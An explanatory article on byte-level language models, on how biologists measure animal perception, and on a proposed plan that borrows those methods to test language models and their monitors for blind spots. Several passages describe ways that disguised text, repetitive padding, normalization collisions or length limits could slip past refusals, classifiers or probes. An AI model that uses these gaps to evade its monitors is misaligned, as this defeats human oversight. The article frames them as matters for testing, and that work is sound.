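### How the Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) introduces BLT, a model that groups bytes into patches. A patch is about as long as a token but doesn't come from a fixed list. The part of BLT that uses the most compute runs once per patch instead of once per byte.

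A separate byte model with 100 million parameters decides where patches begin. It predicts each byte from the ones before it, and the program calculates the entropy of the prediction, the same measure of uncertainty that GlitchMiner uses. A new patch starts wherever the entropy is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2 and some made-up values, "lowest" would work like this:

| Next byte | l | o | w | e | s | t |
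|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New patch? | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

A new patch starts at each byte that is hard to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the first two letters of "George R.R. Martin" are hard to predict and the rest are easy, so "G" is one patch and "eorge R.R. Martin" is another.

BLT then processes the text in this order:

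1. A small network, the local encoder, combines the bytes of each patch into one vector. Besides its own embedding, each byte gets embeddings for the strings of three to eight bytes that end with it.
2. A large network processes the patch vectors, much as an ordinary model processes tokens.
3. Another small network, the local decoder, uses the result to write the next bytes one at a time. It also has access to the individual bytes that came before.

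The patch rule uses only earlier bytes, because later ones don't exist yet when BLT is generating text. The beginning of a text therefore has the same patches whatever follows. With BPE, later text can change how the beginning is tokenized, which is why GPT-2 continued "Hello, worl" with "wide". BLT should avoid that kind of error.

### Learned cuts and converted models

Pagnoni and colleagues train the boundary model separately, so it gets no feedback on whether its cuts help the main network. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train both together in a model called H-Net. For each byte, H-Net calculates

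p = ½ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between a vector for that byte and a vector for the previous one. It cuts between them if p is at least ½. Similar vectors give a p near 0 and stay together.

Training works by small adjustments, but a cut is either made or not. H-Net therefore blends the vectors around uncertain cuts, so a small change in p makes a small change in the output. Another training term keeps the average chunk near a chosen length. The chunks averaged 4.5 to 5 bytes, about as long as BPE tokens. H-Net can also group its chunks into larger chunks, and a version with two levels matched a token model twice its size on standard benchmarks.

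Both teams trained new models from scratch, and Minixhofer and colleagues argue that this is why byte models haven't caught on. Developers of token models keep improving their data and training methods, and a separate line of byte models would need a large investment to keep up. Minixhofer and colleagues instead made their model, Bolmo, by converting Olmo 3 7B, a newer token model in the OLMo series. They first froze the main network and used 9.8 billion tokens of text to train new byte-level parts to reproduce what the old tokenizer and embeddings did. They then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

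Bolmo's boundary predictor learns to copy the old token boundaries and gets more than 99% of them right in prompts by looking one byte ahead. In "the flowerbed", for instance, a predictor that can't look ahead has to predict whether there is a boundary after "flower" before it reads the next letter, which could be "b" or "s".

### Spelling and noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter BLT model with a token model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The token model used the design and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. They also tested Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16 times as much text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings, and the noisy version drops or repeats letters, changes their case or puts spaces between them. The other rows come from CUTE, a set of spelling and editing tasks.

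| Test | Token model, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| HellaSwag with noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% | not given |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% | 1.2% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| All of CUTE | 27.5% | 54.1% | 20.0% |

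Byte models clearly handled noise better than token models trained on the same data. But a token model can reach the same robustness with much more training, as Llama 3.1 did.

The CUTE scores probably exaggerate the difference. Llama 3.1 got 0% on questions that offer two words to choose from, where random guessing would score about 50%, so it must have been answering in the wrong format. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might help the token models.

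BLT spells almost perfectly but inserts a letter correctly only 7.6% of the time. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the letters are in the input and BLT can reproduce them. BLT either never learned the editing operation or can't carry it out reliably.

These results are also the only real support for a statement by Hou and colleagues, who write in the SubTokenTest paper that token-free models "still struggle with character-level tasks". They make this statement in their review of earlier work, and all nine models they tested use tokenizers. They cite only two papers for it, the one on BLT and Yu (2025), *Scaling LLM Pre-training with Vocabulary Curriculum*. Yu's model has 10 million parameters, starts with 92 characters and builds up a vocabulary of 18,276 entries, so it isn't token-free by the end. Yu measured only how well it predicts text and gave it no spelling or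 editing tasks.

The statement was still a fair description of most byte models in 2025. Minixhofer and colleagues ran several of them on CUTE and on EXECUTE, a similar test in other languages:

| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | tokens | 56.9% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| BLT 7B | bytes | 52.3% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 50.8% | 43.8% | 27.0% |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 54.2% | 41.6% | 35.8% |
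| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 78.6% | 71.6% | 48.9% |

The older byte models did no better than Olmo 3 on character tasks. In a separate test of smaller models, two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2% on CUTE, while the token model OLMo 2 1B scored 27.5%. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its tokenizer by training on more text, which is plausible given the math scores.

Bolmo did much better than Olmo 3 partly because its training text included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, though none from the test itself. Olmo 3 still did worse after the same extra training, so the exercises don't explain the whole difference.

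In the cleanest comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Byte Language Models*, 2026) trained byte and token models of five sizes on about the same amount of text, then fine-tuned all of them on a mixture that included CUTE-style tasks. The byte models scored over 99% on CUTE at every size, while the token models rose from 69.9% with 200 million parameters to 80.8% with 3 billion. Reading bytes doesn't by itself teach a model to edit words, but it makes the skill much easier to learn.

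### What byte input costs

Besides reading bytes, Wang and colleagues' byte models had the advantage of processing about four times as many positions for the same text, because they used no patches. They predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation.

To test how much the extra computation mattered, Wang and colleagues ran a token model's layers four times in a row. This closed most of the gap in text prediction, and the model answered general questions better than the standard byte model did. The byte models' advantage in general ability thus seems to come mainly from extra computation. The comparison didn't include spelling, so it's unclear whether extra computation also explains their lead there.

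The measure of text prediction also needs care. Researchers compare byte and token models by bits per byte, where lower is better:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token).

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte favors some tokenizers even before training. An untrained model gives every vocabulary entry about the same probability, so a byte model starts with a loss of log₂ 256, or 8 bits per byte. Wang and colleagues' token models have 49,152 entries and average 4.56 bytes per token, so they start at (log₂ 49,152) / 4.56, or about 3.4 bits per byte. Nobody has measured how much of this advantage remains after training. Among 85 token models trained on the same documents, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks, so a small difference in bits per byte is weak evidence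 of which model is more useful.

BLT avoids most of the extra computation that long sequences require. Pagnoni and colleagues compared it with a token model at equal training computation, and BLT averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks while the token model averaged 60.0%. For these tests, they lowered BLT's patch threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved its scores but added steps for the large network. Longer patches mean fewer steps. With patches averaging 8 bytes, BLT could use nearly 50% less computation per byte than a token model when running.

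Reducing a byte model's computation doesn't always make it faster, however. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at Meta, says that writing one byte at a time is slow and that this is the main limit on byte models' usefulness. It introduces versions of BLT that produce several bytes per step. Bolmo became faster than Olmo 3, the model it was converted from, only when its patches averaged about 6.6 bytes, longer than Olmo 3's tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that a byte model with a billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger model, eventually overtook its token-based counterpart but used about 31% more computation on the same data.

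Speculative decoding may also help. In this method, a small model drafts text and a large one checks several steps at once. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the large model accepted about 9.5 bytes per check whether the two models used bytes or tokens. The last bytes of a word are so easy to predict that they hardly slow decoding down.

BLT, Bolmo and several other byte models are available to download, but Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on tokens.

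### Which blind spots bytes would remove

Under-trained vocabulary entries should disappear in a pure byte model. Its embedding table has no row for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the letters in that name are common in text. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, and Wang and colleagues use them for control markers such as padding. Alternative tokenizations should also disappear, since "lowest" has nine token sequences in the toy vocabulary but only one byte sequence.

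Bolmo is an exception to both. To save computation, it keeps Olmo 3's token embeddings and adds one to each byte's own embedding, using the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. In the toy vocabulary, the last letter of "lowest" would get the embedding for "est". A token embedding that was never trained could still add noise, though the model would also receive the byte's own embedding. Bolmo also marks whether a patch ends at each byte it writes, so it can write the same text with different patch boundaries. No one has tested whether the added embeddings or the varying boundaries cause errors.

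Models that read bytes will probably still make counting errors. Token models miscount repeated words even when each word is a single token, so splitting text into separate letters is unlikely to fix this. CUTE has no counting task, and none of these papers tests the prediction.

Disguised text is likely to remain a problem too. A Cyrillic "а" still has different bytes from a Latin "a", and Base64 text still has to be decoded. If developers teach a byte model to refuse only plainly written requests, the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described would remain. It could even grow, because a model that reads noisy text better may follow disguised requests that a token model wouldn't understand. This is also untested, since the papers measure how well byte models read altered text and not what they refuse.

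Patches also have a weakness that fixed tokens don't, because their boundaries depend on the preceding text. GPT-2's tokenizer turns " world" into 995 wherever the word appears. In BLT, if "lowest" has already occurred several times, the "e" becomes easy to predict and the whole word may form one patch. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that patches grew longer in repetitive material such as multiple-choice questions, a problem they call entropy drift. In their largest run, they reset the boundary model at each new line and cut where entropy rose sharply from one byte to the next, instead of wherever it was high.

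When patches are longer, the large network runs fewer steps on the same words. A user might therefore be able to weaken BLT's processing of a request by putting repetitive text before it. A developer who changes the patch threshold after safety testing would change how the model processes every prompt, without changing its weights. A probe on the large network would then receive a different number of hidden states for the same text. These are predictions from the design, and nobody has reported testing them.

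## How biologists find out what an animal can perceive

Sensory ecology studies what information animals take in from their surroundings and how they use it. Much of it goes back to Jakob von Uexküll, an Estonian-born physiologist who, according to *Mind After Uexküll* (2020), spent the 1890s experimenting on frogs, squid and sea urchins before he turned to writing. Biologists got the term *Umwelt* from him. It is an ordinary German word for surroundings, which he used to mean an animal's sensory world. His best-known example is the tick, which can't see or hear the mammal it will feed on. It responds only to the smell of butyric acid from the mammal's skin, then to warmth, then to the feel of hair.

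Species that share a sense can still perceive very different things with it. Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, note that bees see ultraviolet light and bats hear ultrasound, while humans do neither. They ask whether biologists could map what an animal perceives, so that the distance between two colors or scents would predict how similar the animal finds them. Animals can't report what they perceive, so biologists measure their sense organs and observe how they respond when a stimulus changes.

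### A colored card among greys

In the 1880s the English naturalist John Lubbock put honey on colored cards and found that honeybees learned to return to the right color. This didn't prove that bees see color, because cards of different colors usually differ in brightness too. A color-blind bee could have learned to go to the darker card.

Brightness is hard to rule out because a light-sensitive cell's response doesn't depend on the wavelength of the light it has absorbed, as Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003) explain in *Animal colour vision*. The cell absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but a weak green light and a strong red one can still produce the same response. An animal with only one type of receptor therefore can't separate color from brightness, and neither can an animal that has several types but uses only one for the task.

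An experimenter could try to make the two cards equally bright to the animal, but early researchers matched them by human eyesight. Measuring the animal's own sensitivity is better but still unreliable, because that sensitivity can change with the task. Goldfish, for instance, give different results when they learn to prefer a colored target over a dark one than when they learn to prefer the dark one.

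In 1914 the Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch found a way to test whether bees see color or only brightness (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014, *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*). He trained bees to visit a colored card by feeding them sugar water on it. Then he took the food away and put the card among grey cards of 30 (later 15) different shades. At least one grey should have matched the colored card in brightness, so bees that relied on brightness alone should have confused the two, but the bees kept choosing the colored card. The ant researcher Auguste Forel had proposed this design a few years earlier, and biologists still use it. *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee* (2023) describes one version with greys and another in which the bees must pick the trained color from among other colors.

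Not everyone accepted the conclusion. *How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* (2015) points out that von Frisch's bees couldn't tell bluish-green from grey, and that his contemporary Carl von Hess trained bees on yellow and found that they confused it with other colors. The bees may have confused bluish-green with grey because the grey papers reflected little ultraviolet. Ultraviolet and blue-green light together look white to a bee, so grey paper that reflected little ultraviolet would have looked blue-green.

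Later evidence makes it hard to doubt that bees see color. In 1956 Karl Daumer mixed colored lights until bees could no longer distinguish the mixture from another color, and concluded that their color vision has three primaries. Recordings from single cells then gave the same number independently, showing three types of receptor, most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green.

Other experiments apply von Frisch's idea to animals that are harder to train. One species of *Heliconius* butterfly could not learn to visit a medium grey, because it always went to the brightest shade. But it learned to visit two different yellows in turn, which can't both have been the brightest. Toads jump at cards that look like prey and lose interest after a while. They started jumping again when the color changed, but not when one grey replaced another.

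Negative results are harder to interpret. Many researchers failed to teach cats and dogs to distinguish colors, and until the 1960s nobody was sure that these animals could. Kelber and colleagues suggest that mammals may prefer to rely on brightness. If so, the failures showed which cue the animals used, not what they could see. A 1987 experiment with a different design gave a clear answer for cats. The researchers chose greens and purples that should look alike to a cat with only the two well-established types of color receptor. The cats told them apart, so a third type must have contributed.

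Even a clear positive result applies only to the kind of behavior tested. Bees use color to find flowers, but they detect movement with signals from a single receptor type, so they are color-blind when detecting movement.

### Distances in units of noise

The grey-card test shows whether an animal sees color but not how small a difference it can detect. The smallest difference that a receiver can reliably detect is its just noticeable difference (JND). In 1998 Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio proposed a way to predict it from measurements of the eye. Their receptor-noise model assumes that the nervous system identifies colors by comparing the signals of different receptor types, that a change in brightness alone has no effect on this comparison, and that random noise in the receptors sets the limit. For an animal with two receptor types, the distance between two colors is

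ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| / √(e₁² + e₂²).

Here Δf₁ and Δf₂ are the differences between the two colors in the signals from the first and second receptor types, and e₁ and e₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in those signals. ΔS is the distance between the colors in JNDs, and the model predicts that an animal can just tell them apart when ΔS is 1.

The numerator is the change in the comparison between the receptors. The denominator is the noise in that comparison, because the variances of two independent sources of noise add. *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* (Clark, Santer and Brebner, 2017) describes ΔS as the number of standard deviations between the two colors.

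Suppose that Δf₁ = 0.2, Δf₂ = 0.05, e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.1. Then

ΔS = 0.15 / √(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.15 / 0.112 ≈ 1.3,

so the animal should just be able to tell the colors apart. If the second receptor type were as quiet as the first (e₂ = 0.05), ΔS would rise to 2.1. If the second color were merely brighter, both signals would change by the same amount and ΔS would be 0.

Clark and colleagues extended the formula to any number of receptor types:

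ΔS² = [Σ (Δfᵢ − Δfⱼ)² / (eᵢ² eⱼ²)] / [Σ 1/eₖ²].

The upper sum runs over all pairs of receptor types and the lower one over all types. With two types, this formula reduces to the one above.

To get the receptor signals, biologists measure the light in the animal's habitat, how much of each wavelength a surface reflects, and how strongly each receptor type responds to each wavelength. The noise in each receptor type is harder to measure. They usually estimate it as e = v/√n, where v is the noise in a single cell and n is the relative number of cells of that type, because averaging over more cells reduces the noise. According to *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor* (2021), biologists had measured v in only one invertebrate, the honeybee, where it was 0.074. The paper uses this value for the spider, so its distances depend on an untested assumption that the two animals'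 receptors are equally noisy.

In good light, the model fits color thresholds in birds, mammals and insects well. It often fails for vertebrates in dim light, probably because they then also use brightness, which the model leaves out. It can also fail for strong colors. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* (2022) tested triggerfish on highly saturated greens and blues. If the model were exactly right, every threshold would have been a ΔS of 1. The measurable thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 5.8, and for one series of blues no fish reached the threshold even at 4.6. A ΔS of 3 could therefore be obvious to the fish for one pair of colors and undetectable for another.

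Kelber and colleagues stress that the color distance ΔS predicts only whether an animal can tell two colors apart. Once the animal can do so every time, a larger ΔS doesn't mean that the colors look more different to it.

For quantities such as size, loudness or number, the JND usually depends on how large the stimulus already is. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025) combined 40 estimates from 34 studies of 29 species in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*. They modeled the difference an animal perceives as

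perceived difference = ΔI / Iᵏ,

where ΔI is the actual difference between two stimuli and I is their average. If k is 0, only the absolute difference matters. If k is 1, only the proportional difference matters, which is Weber's law. Two fish of 10 and 12 cm then differ by 2/11, or 0.18, while fish of 50 and 52 cm differ by only 2/51, or 0.04.

The average k was 0.96, very close to Weber's law, but the estimates varied a lot. Only 13 of the 40 roughly followed the law. The effect of magnitude was weaker than the law predicts in 8 and stronger in 10, while in 3 the animals did better with larger stimuli. The other 6 showed no clear effect. Closely related species were no more alike than distant ones, so a threshold measured in one species is a poor predictor of its relatives' thresholds.

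### Mimicry through the prey's eyes

Hamlets are small predatory fish of Caribbean reefs that come in many color forms. Some resemble harmless species, and biologists have long suspected that this lets hamlets get close to their prey, a strategy called aggressive mimicry. But it was people who had noticed the resemblance, often in flash photographs. In *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (2020) asked whether the prey could tell the hamlets from the harmless species.

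In one study, biologists compared two suspected mimics with the species they seem to copy: the butter hamlet with the four-eye butterflyfish, and the black hamlet with the dusky damselfish. They also included the barred hamlet, which isn't thought to mimic anything. On a reef in Panama, they measured the underwater light at several depths and the light reflected from seven matching spots on the bodies of 42 fish. They then calculated how different the spots would look to the hamlets' two most common prey, a small goby and a mysid shrimp.

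The goby's eyes have two types of color receptor with nearly the same sensitivity, peaking at 531 and 539 nanometers, so the fish probably has very little color vision. The search could have missed a rare blue receptor, so Pierotti and colleagues ran the model both with and without one. For the shrimp, they assumed a single receptor type, as in related species.

| Pair | Color, to the goby | Brightness, to the goby | Brightness, to the shrimp |
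|---|---|---|---|
| Butter hamlet and butterflyfish | below threshold at all seven spots | below threshold at all seven spots | below threshold at all seven spots |
| Black hamlet and damselfish | at or below threshold | above threshold at several spots | above threshold at all seven spots |

Only the butter hamlet passed. The black hamlet matched the damselfish in color, but some of its spots differed in brightness by more than ten just-noticeable differences (JNDs).

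The calculation also shows why a significance test isn't enough. The test can show that two groups of fish differ on average, but not whether a goby would notice. When the model included a blue receptor, one spot on the butter hamlet differed significantly in color from the same spot on the butterflyfish, but the distance was less than 0.31 JND, too small for the goby to detect.

Pierotti and colleagues then blurred photographs of the reef to match each animal's eyesight. The goby can resolve about 0.4 degrees, or roughly 2 millimeters at a distance of 25 centimeters. That is enough to see the barred hamlet's dark bars and the black spot near the tail that the butter hamlet shares with the butterflyfish. The shrimp can resolve only 7.7 degrees, or more than 3 centimeters at the same distance. It can probably do little more than tell bright moving objects from dark ones, so a hamlet may not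 need a very good disguise to fool it.

The study predicts what gobies can see based on their eyes. Nobody tested whether gobies flee from one fish and ignore the other, and the noise in the goby's receptors is an estimate. The case for the butter hamlet is stronger because earlier fieldwork found that butter hamlets made a larger share of their strikes at prey while following a butterflyfish than one would expect if following it didn't help.

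The goby has poor eyesight and hardly any color vision, so its eyesight could not have favored such a close match in yellow. Pierotti and colleagues suggest that the resemblance first evolved to deceive groupers and snappers, which eat hamlets, see color better, and tend to avoid the spiny butterflyfish. Hamlets could then have started using it to deceive their own prey.

### A signal that the predator sees poorly

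A mimic benefits when its receiver can't tell it from what it imitates, but other animals benefit when one receiver detects a signal and another doesn't. Male swordtails, small freshwater fish from Mexico, have stripes that reflect ultraviolet light. Cummings, Rosenthal and Ryan (2003), in *A private ultraviolet channel in visual communication*, tested whether these stripes attract females without attracting the swordtails' main predator, the Mexican tetra.

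Biologists put a female fish in a tank with a male behind a window at each end, and placed a filter that blocked only ultraviolet in front of one male. According to Science News' *Secret Signal*, the unfiltered male was twice as likely to attract the female. Tetras tested with the same males and setup showed no preference. The lenses of their eyes block ultraviolet, which could explain the result.

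Swordtails reflect more ultraviolet in habitats where tetras are more common. Males of *Xiphophorus malinche*, a related species that lives with few tetras, reflect very little, and ultraviolet plays no part in their courtship. These differences also fit the idea that predators drove the evolution of the signal, although habitats with many tetras may differ in other ways too.

Such strong evidence is unusual, and *Color signaling in conspicuous red sticklebacks* (2008) describes experimental support for private visual channels as scarce. Many researchers assumed that ultraviolet plumage gives birds a private channel, because most mammals that hunt birds probably can't see ultraviolet. Stevens and Cuthill (2007) object in *Hidden Messages* that the main predators of songbirds are often birds of prey, which can see it. The visual ecologist Sönke Johnsen told Milius, a reporter for Science News,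 that the ultraviolet markings on damselfish faces are "secret to us." He wanted to know which other reef species could see the markings before anyone called them private.

### Sensitivity and willingness to respond

The tetras' behavior alone doesn't prove that they can't see the stripes, because they might see them and not care. The measurements of their lenses make this less likely. So does the tetras' preference for large males, which the females share, because it shows that tetras respond to how a male looks.

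A choice test measures motivation as well as perception, which Worsley and colleagues name as an important limitation of their own analysis. A foraging animal may deliberately return to the poorer of two food sources to check whether it has improved, and the experimenter will count this as a failure to tell them apart. Animals also trade accuracy for speed when mistakes have minor consequences.

Signal detection theory deals with part of this problem. It separates how well an animal can distinguish a signal from background noise (its sensitivity) from how much evidence it needs before it responds (its criterion). The experimenter presents the signal on some trials and leaves it out on others, then counts hits, which are "yes" responses when the signal was there, and false alarms, which are "yes" responses when it wasn't. The standard measure of sensitivity, called d-prime, is

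d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. The table compares two imaginary animals that hear a signal on half the trials.

| Animal | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 74% | 0 − (−2) = 2 |

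The cautious animal hears just as well, but it misses half the signals and gets fewer answers right because it needs more evidence before it reports hearing one.

Like ΔS, d′ is a difference divided by noise. An animal with a d′ of 1 that has to choose between two stimuli would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that researchers usually take as the threshold in such tests.

Alves-Pinto, Sollini and Sumner (2012), in *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, checked whether this separation works in practice. They trained five ferrets to listen for a tone in steady noise and to lick one water spout if they heard it and another if they didn't. In some sessions the tone always had the same loudness, and in others it varied from trial to trial. If the theory holds, switching between these two methods should affect the ferrets' criterion but not their sensitivity.

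That is largely what happened. Hearing thresholds didn't differ significantly between the two methods, and a measure of performance that corrects for the criterion differed in only one ferret. Hits and false alarms did change. When all the tones in a session were faint, most of the ferrets gave more false alarms, as expected if they were lowering their criterion to earn more water. They also tended to switch spouts after a reward, although the tone was equally likely on every trial. A simulation showed that this habit barely affected the thresholds.

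However, d′ also falls if an animal guesses at random on some trials or keeps shifting its criterion, so a low d′ doesn't always mean poor hearing. Easy trials help detect this, because an animal that pays attention should get nearly all of them right. Most of the ferrets did, and Alves-Pinto and colleagues estimated that they guessed on no more than 5% of trials.

### Human senses as a source of error

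Researchers choose which stimuli to test, and they choose with human senses. Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019), in *Von Uexküll Revisited*, argue that biologists now readily accept that animals can sense things humans can't, but are worse at noticing when an animal misses something that is obvious to people. They describe three mistakes:

- assuming that an animal perceives a stimulus in the way people perceive or measure it
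- giving too much importance to stimuli that look complex or striking to people
- assuming that animals divide the sensory world into the same categories as scientists do.

The jumping spider *Saitis barbipes* has no red receptor, though males have bright red markings that females lack. The markings may still matter to a female as dark patches, or to some other animal that does see red. A person would naturally guess that the red attracts females, but an experiment designed around that guess would start from the wrong assumption.

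Perceptual categories are harder to check because biologists can't infer them from an animal's receptors. Nowicki's group has found evidence that songbirds may perceive the range from orange to red in categories rather than continuously. A bird could then find it harder to tell apart two shades within one category than two shades on either side of a boundary, even if a spectrometer measured the same difference for both pairs.

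Researchers can also misjudge their own equipment by relying on human senses. Before the ultraviolet experiment, Michael Ryan's group had tested female swordtails for about 14 years without finding a clear preference for males with swords. Cummings thinks the old setups hid the preference by blocking ultraviolet, which nobody noticed because people can't see it. Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues (2024) write in *Through an animal's eye* that no researcher would deny the need to account for an animal's senses, yet many still unintentionally use themselves as the reference point. Caves and colleagues recommend combining sensory physiology with tests of behavior. For the swordtails, that would have meant measuring which wavelengths the females' eyes detect and checking that the tank let those wavelengths through.

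## A test plan for language models drawn from the study of animal senses

Nobody seems to have published a plan for testing language models and their monitors the way biologists test animal senses. The six steps below are a new combination of methods that researchers have mostly used separately. In the nearest proposal, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) want AI researchers to borrow from the study of animal minds. They warn against underrating a subject because the test doesn't suit it. Early experiments suggested that dogs can't keep track of a hidden object when someone moves it, but the container that carried the object had distracted the dogs. Similarly, a tester can conclude that a model can't do arithmetic when the problem is how its tokenizer groups digits. Voudouris and colleagues also warn against overrating a subject, as people did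 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner.

Their essay is about cognition rather than perception and sets out no procedure. *CheeseBench* (2026) does have procedures, but it adapts published experiments on rodent behavior, in which the model learns only from rewards. A plan for blind spots would look more like this:

| Step | With an animal | With a model and its monitors |
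|---|---|---|
| 1. Take inventory | measure the lenses and receptors | list each component's tokenizer and normalization |
| 2. Predict confusions | calculate which colors should look alike | find texts that turn into the same or similar tokens |
| 3. Look inside | record from nerve cells | check whether hidden states carry the difference |
| 4. Test behavior | vary color and brightness separately | vary the text and its split separately |
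| 5. Measure thresholds | find the just noticeable difference | increase a disturbance in small steps |
| 6. Compare receivers | show one signal to a mate and a predator | give the same inputs to the model and each monitor |

### Hearing thresholds from a neural network

The best evidence that such measurements work on artificial systems comes from research on hearing. In *Psychoacoustic Phenomena Explained by Auditory Task Optimization*, Saddler, Dau and McDermott (2024) trained a neural network on 7.6 million simulated scenes to locate sounds and to recognize words, voices and everyday noises. Its input imitated the signals in the human auditory nerve. They then gave the network a standard hearing test that it had not been trained on. In each trial, the network received two bursts of noise, one of which wavered in loudness. A linear classifier, the same kind of tool as a probe, had to identify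 the wavering burst from the network's internal activity. The network's threshold was the faintest wavering that the classifier could reliably detect.

These thresholds resembled those of human listeners. Thresholds from an untrained network didn't, and neither did thresholds taken directly from the simulated nerve signals, so the resemblance depended on what the network had learned. *Perceptual sensitivity is explained by optimization for ecological tasks* (Saddler, Dau and McDermott, October 2026) extended the method to 1,632 thresholds covering many dimensions of sound. These thresholds closely matched those of people who took the same tests.

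In the receptor-noise model, random noise sets the threshold for what an animal can tell apart. Saddler and colleagues suggest in the later paper that the threshold depends instead on how well a linear classifier can separate two stimuli in the learned representations. This matters for language models because they produce practically the same hidden states every time they receive the same tokens, so they would have little in the way of thresholds to measure if thresholds required internal noise.

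Unlike text, sound varies smoothly, so these results don't prove that the method will work on text. But the procedure and its two controls are easy to apply to text.

### Taking inventory and predicting confusions

A tester starts by listing everything that receives the text: the model, the classifiers on its input and output, any probes, and the people who read the logs. The list should record each component's exact tokenizer, its normalization, the longest input it accepts and, for a reasoning model, its token limit. It should also include the test equipment, because a script that strips invisible characters from a prompt before sending it would spoil the experiment. The tanks in early swordtail experiments may have done the same by blocking ultraviolet light.

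*TokEval* automates part of this. It runs sixteen checks on a tokenizer, including whether it can encode every byte, whether text is unchanged after encoding and decoding, and whether every vocabulary entry is reachable. It also measures how often the bytes of a single character are split across tokens. None of this requires running a model, so it often takes only seconds.

The inventory already implies some confusions. If N stands for a component's normalization and E for its encoding, the component can't tell text x from text y when

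E(N(x)) = E(N(y)).

A classifier that applies NFKC, for example, gets the same input from 2⁵ and 25. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) mention in *TokSuite* that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, can't represent curly braces. If both braces become the same placeholder, a classifier built on T5 can't tell {a} from }a{. A classifier with a length limit also can't distinguish two texts that differ only after the cutoff.

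Metamers are different stimuli that a receiver can't tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced them for networks that recognize images and speech. They adjusted random noise until it caused nearly the same activity, at a chosen stage of the network, as a natural image or sound. The network then classified both alike, but when the match was at a late stage, people could hardly ever recognize what the adjusted noise was supposed to be. Later stages in such networks can't restore a difference that an earlier stage has lost, which is a good reason to check the tokenizer first.

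Finding exact metamers for a tokenizer is much easier, because a program can compare the token sequences directly. People who read logs are receivers too, so the tester should also list pairs that only people would confuse, such as a word spelled with a Latin "a" and the same word spelled with a Cyrillic one.

Any pair with different tokens needs further testing. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, a standard transformer has zero probability of giving two different token sequences exactly the same final hidden state. They found no such collision in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof doesn't cover models whose developers have rounded the weights to save memory. In general, a difference between two token sequences still exists inside the model, but the model may not use it.

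### Looking for the difference inside the model

Because hidden states nearly always differ, the tester needs to know how large the difference is. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured this in OLMo 2 7B. They gave the model programming problems in canonical and non-canonical tokens and compared the hidden states h at the last token:

x = h(new split) − h(canonical split).

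They averaged x over many splits at each layer, then did the same with typos for comparison. During pretraining, the average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers but didn't disappear, so the model was gradually learning to treat different splits alike. The displacement grew in the final layer, but that layer's output is just the previous layer's output after a rescaling step, so some of the growth may reflect the change of scale. A tester could avoid this problem by dividing the length of x by the length of h.

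A small displacement in an important direction can matter even when a larger one in another direction is harmless. The tester should therefore also train a probe on the property of interest, such as whether a request concerns explosives, and check that it still works on the altered text. Saddler and colleagues' controls apply here too. If a probe does equally well on an untrained model or on the raw token numbers, its success is not evidence of what the model has learned.

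Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, as the studies of counting found. The tester also has to shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. If the probe fails on text whose tokens do contain the information, the model probably hasn't learned it. If the probe succeeds and the answer is still wrong, the model is more likely failing to use what it has learned.

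### Separating the text from its split

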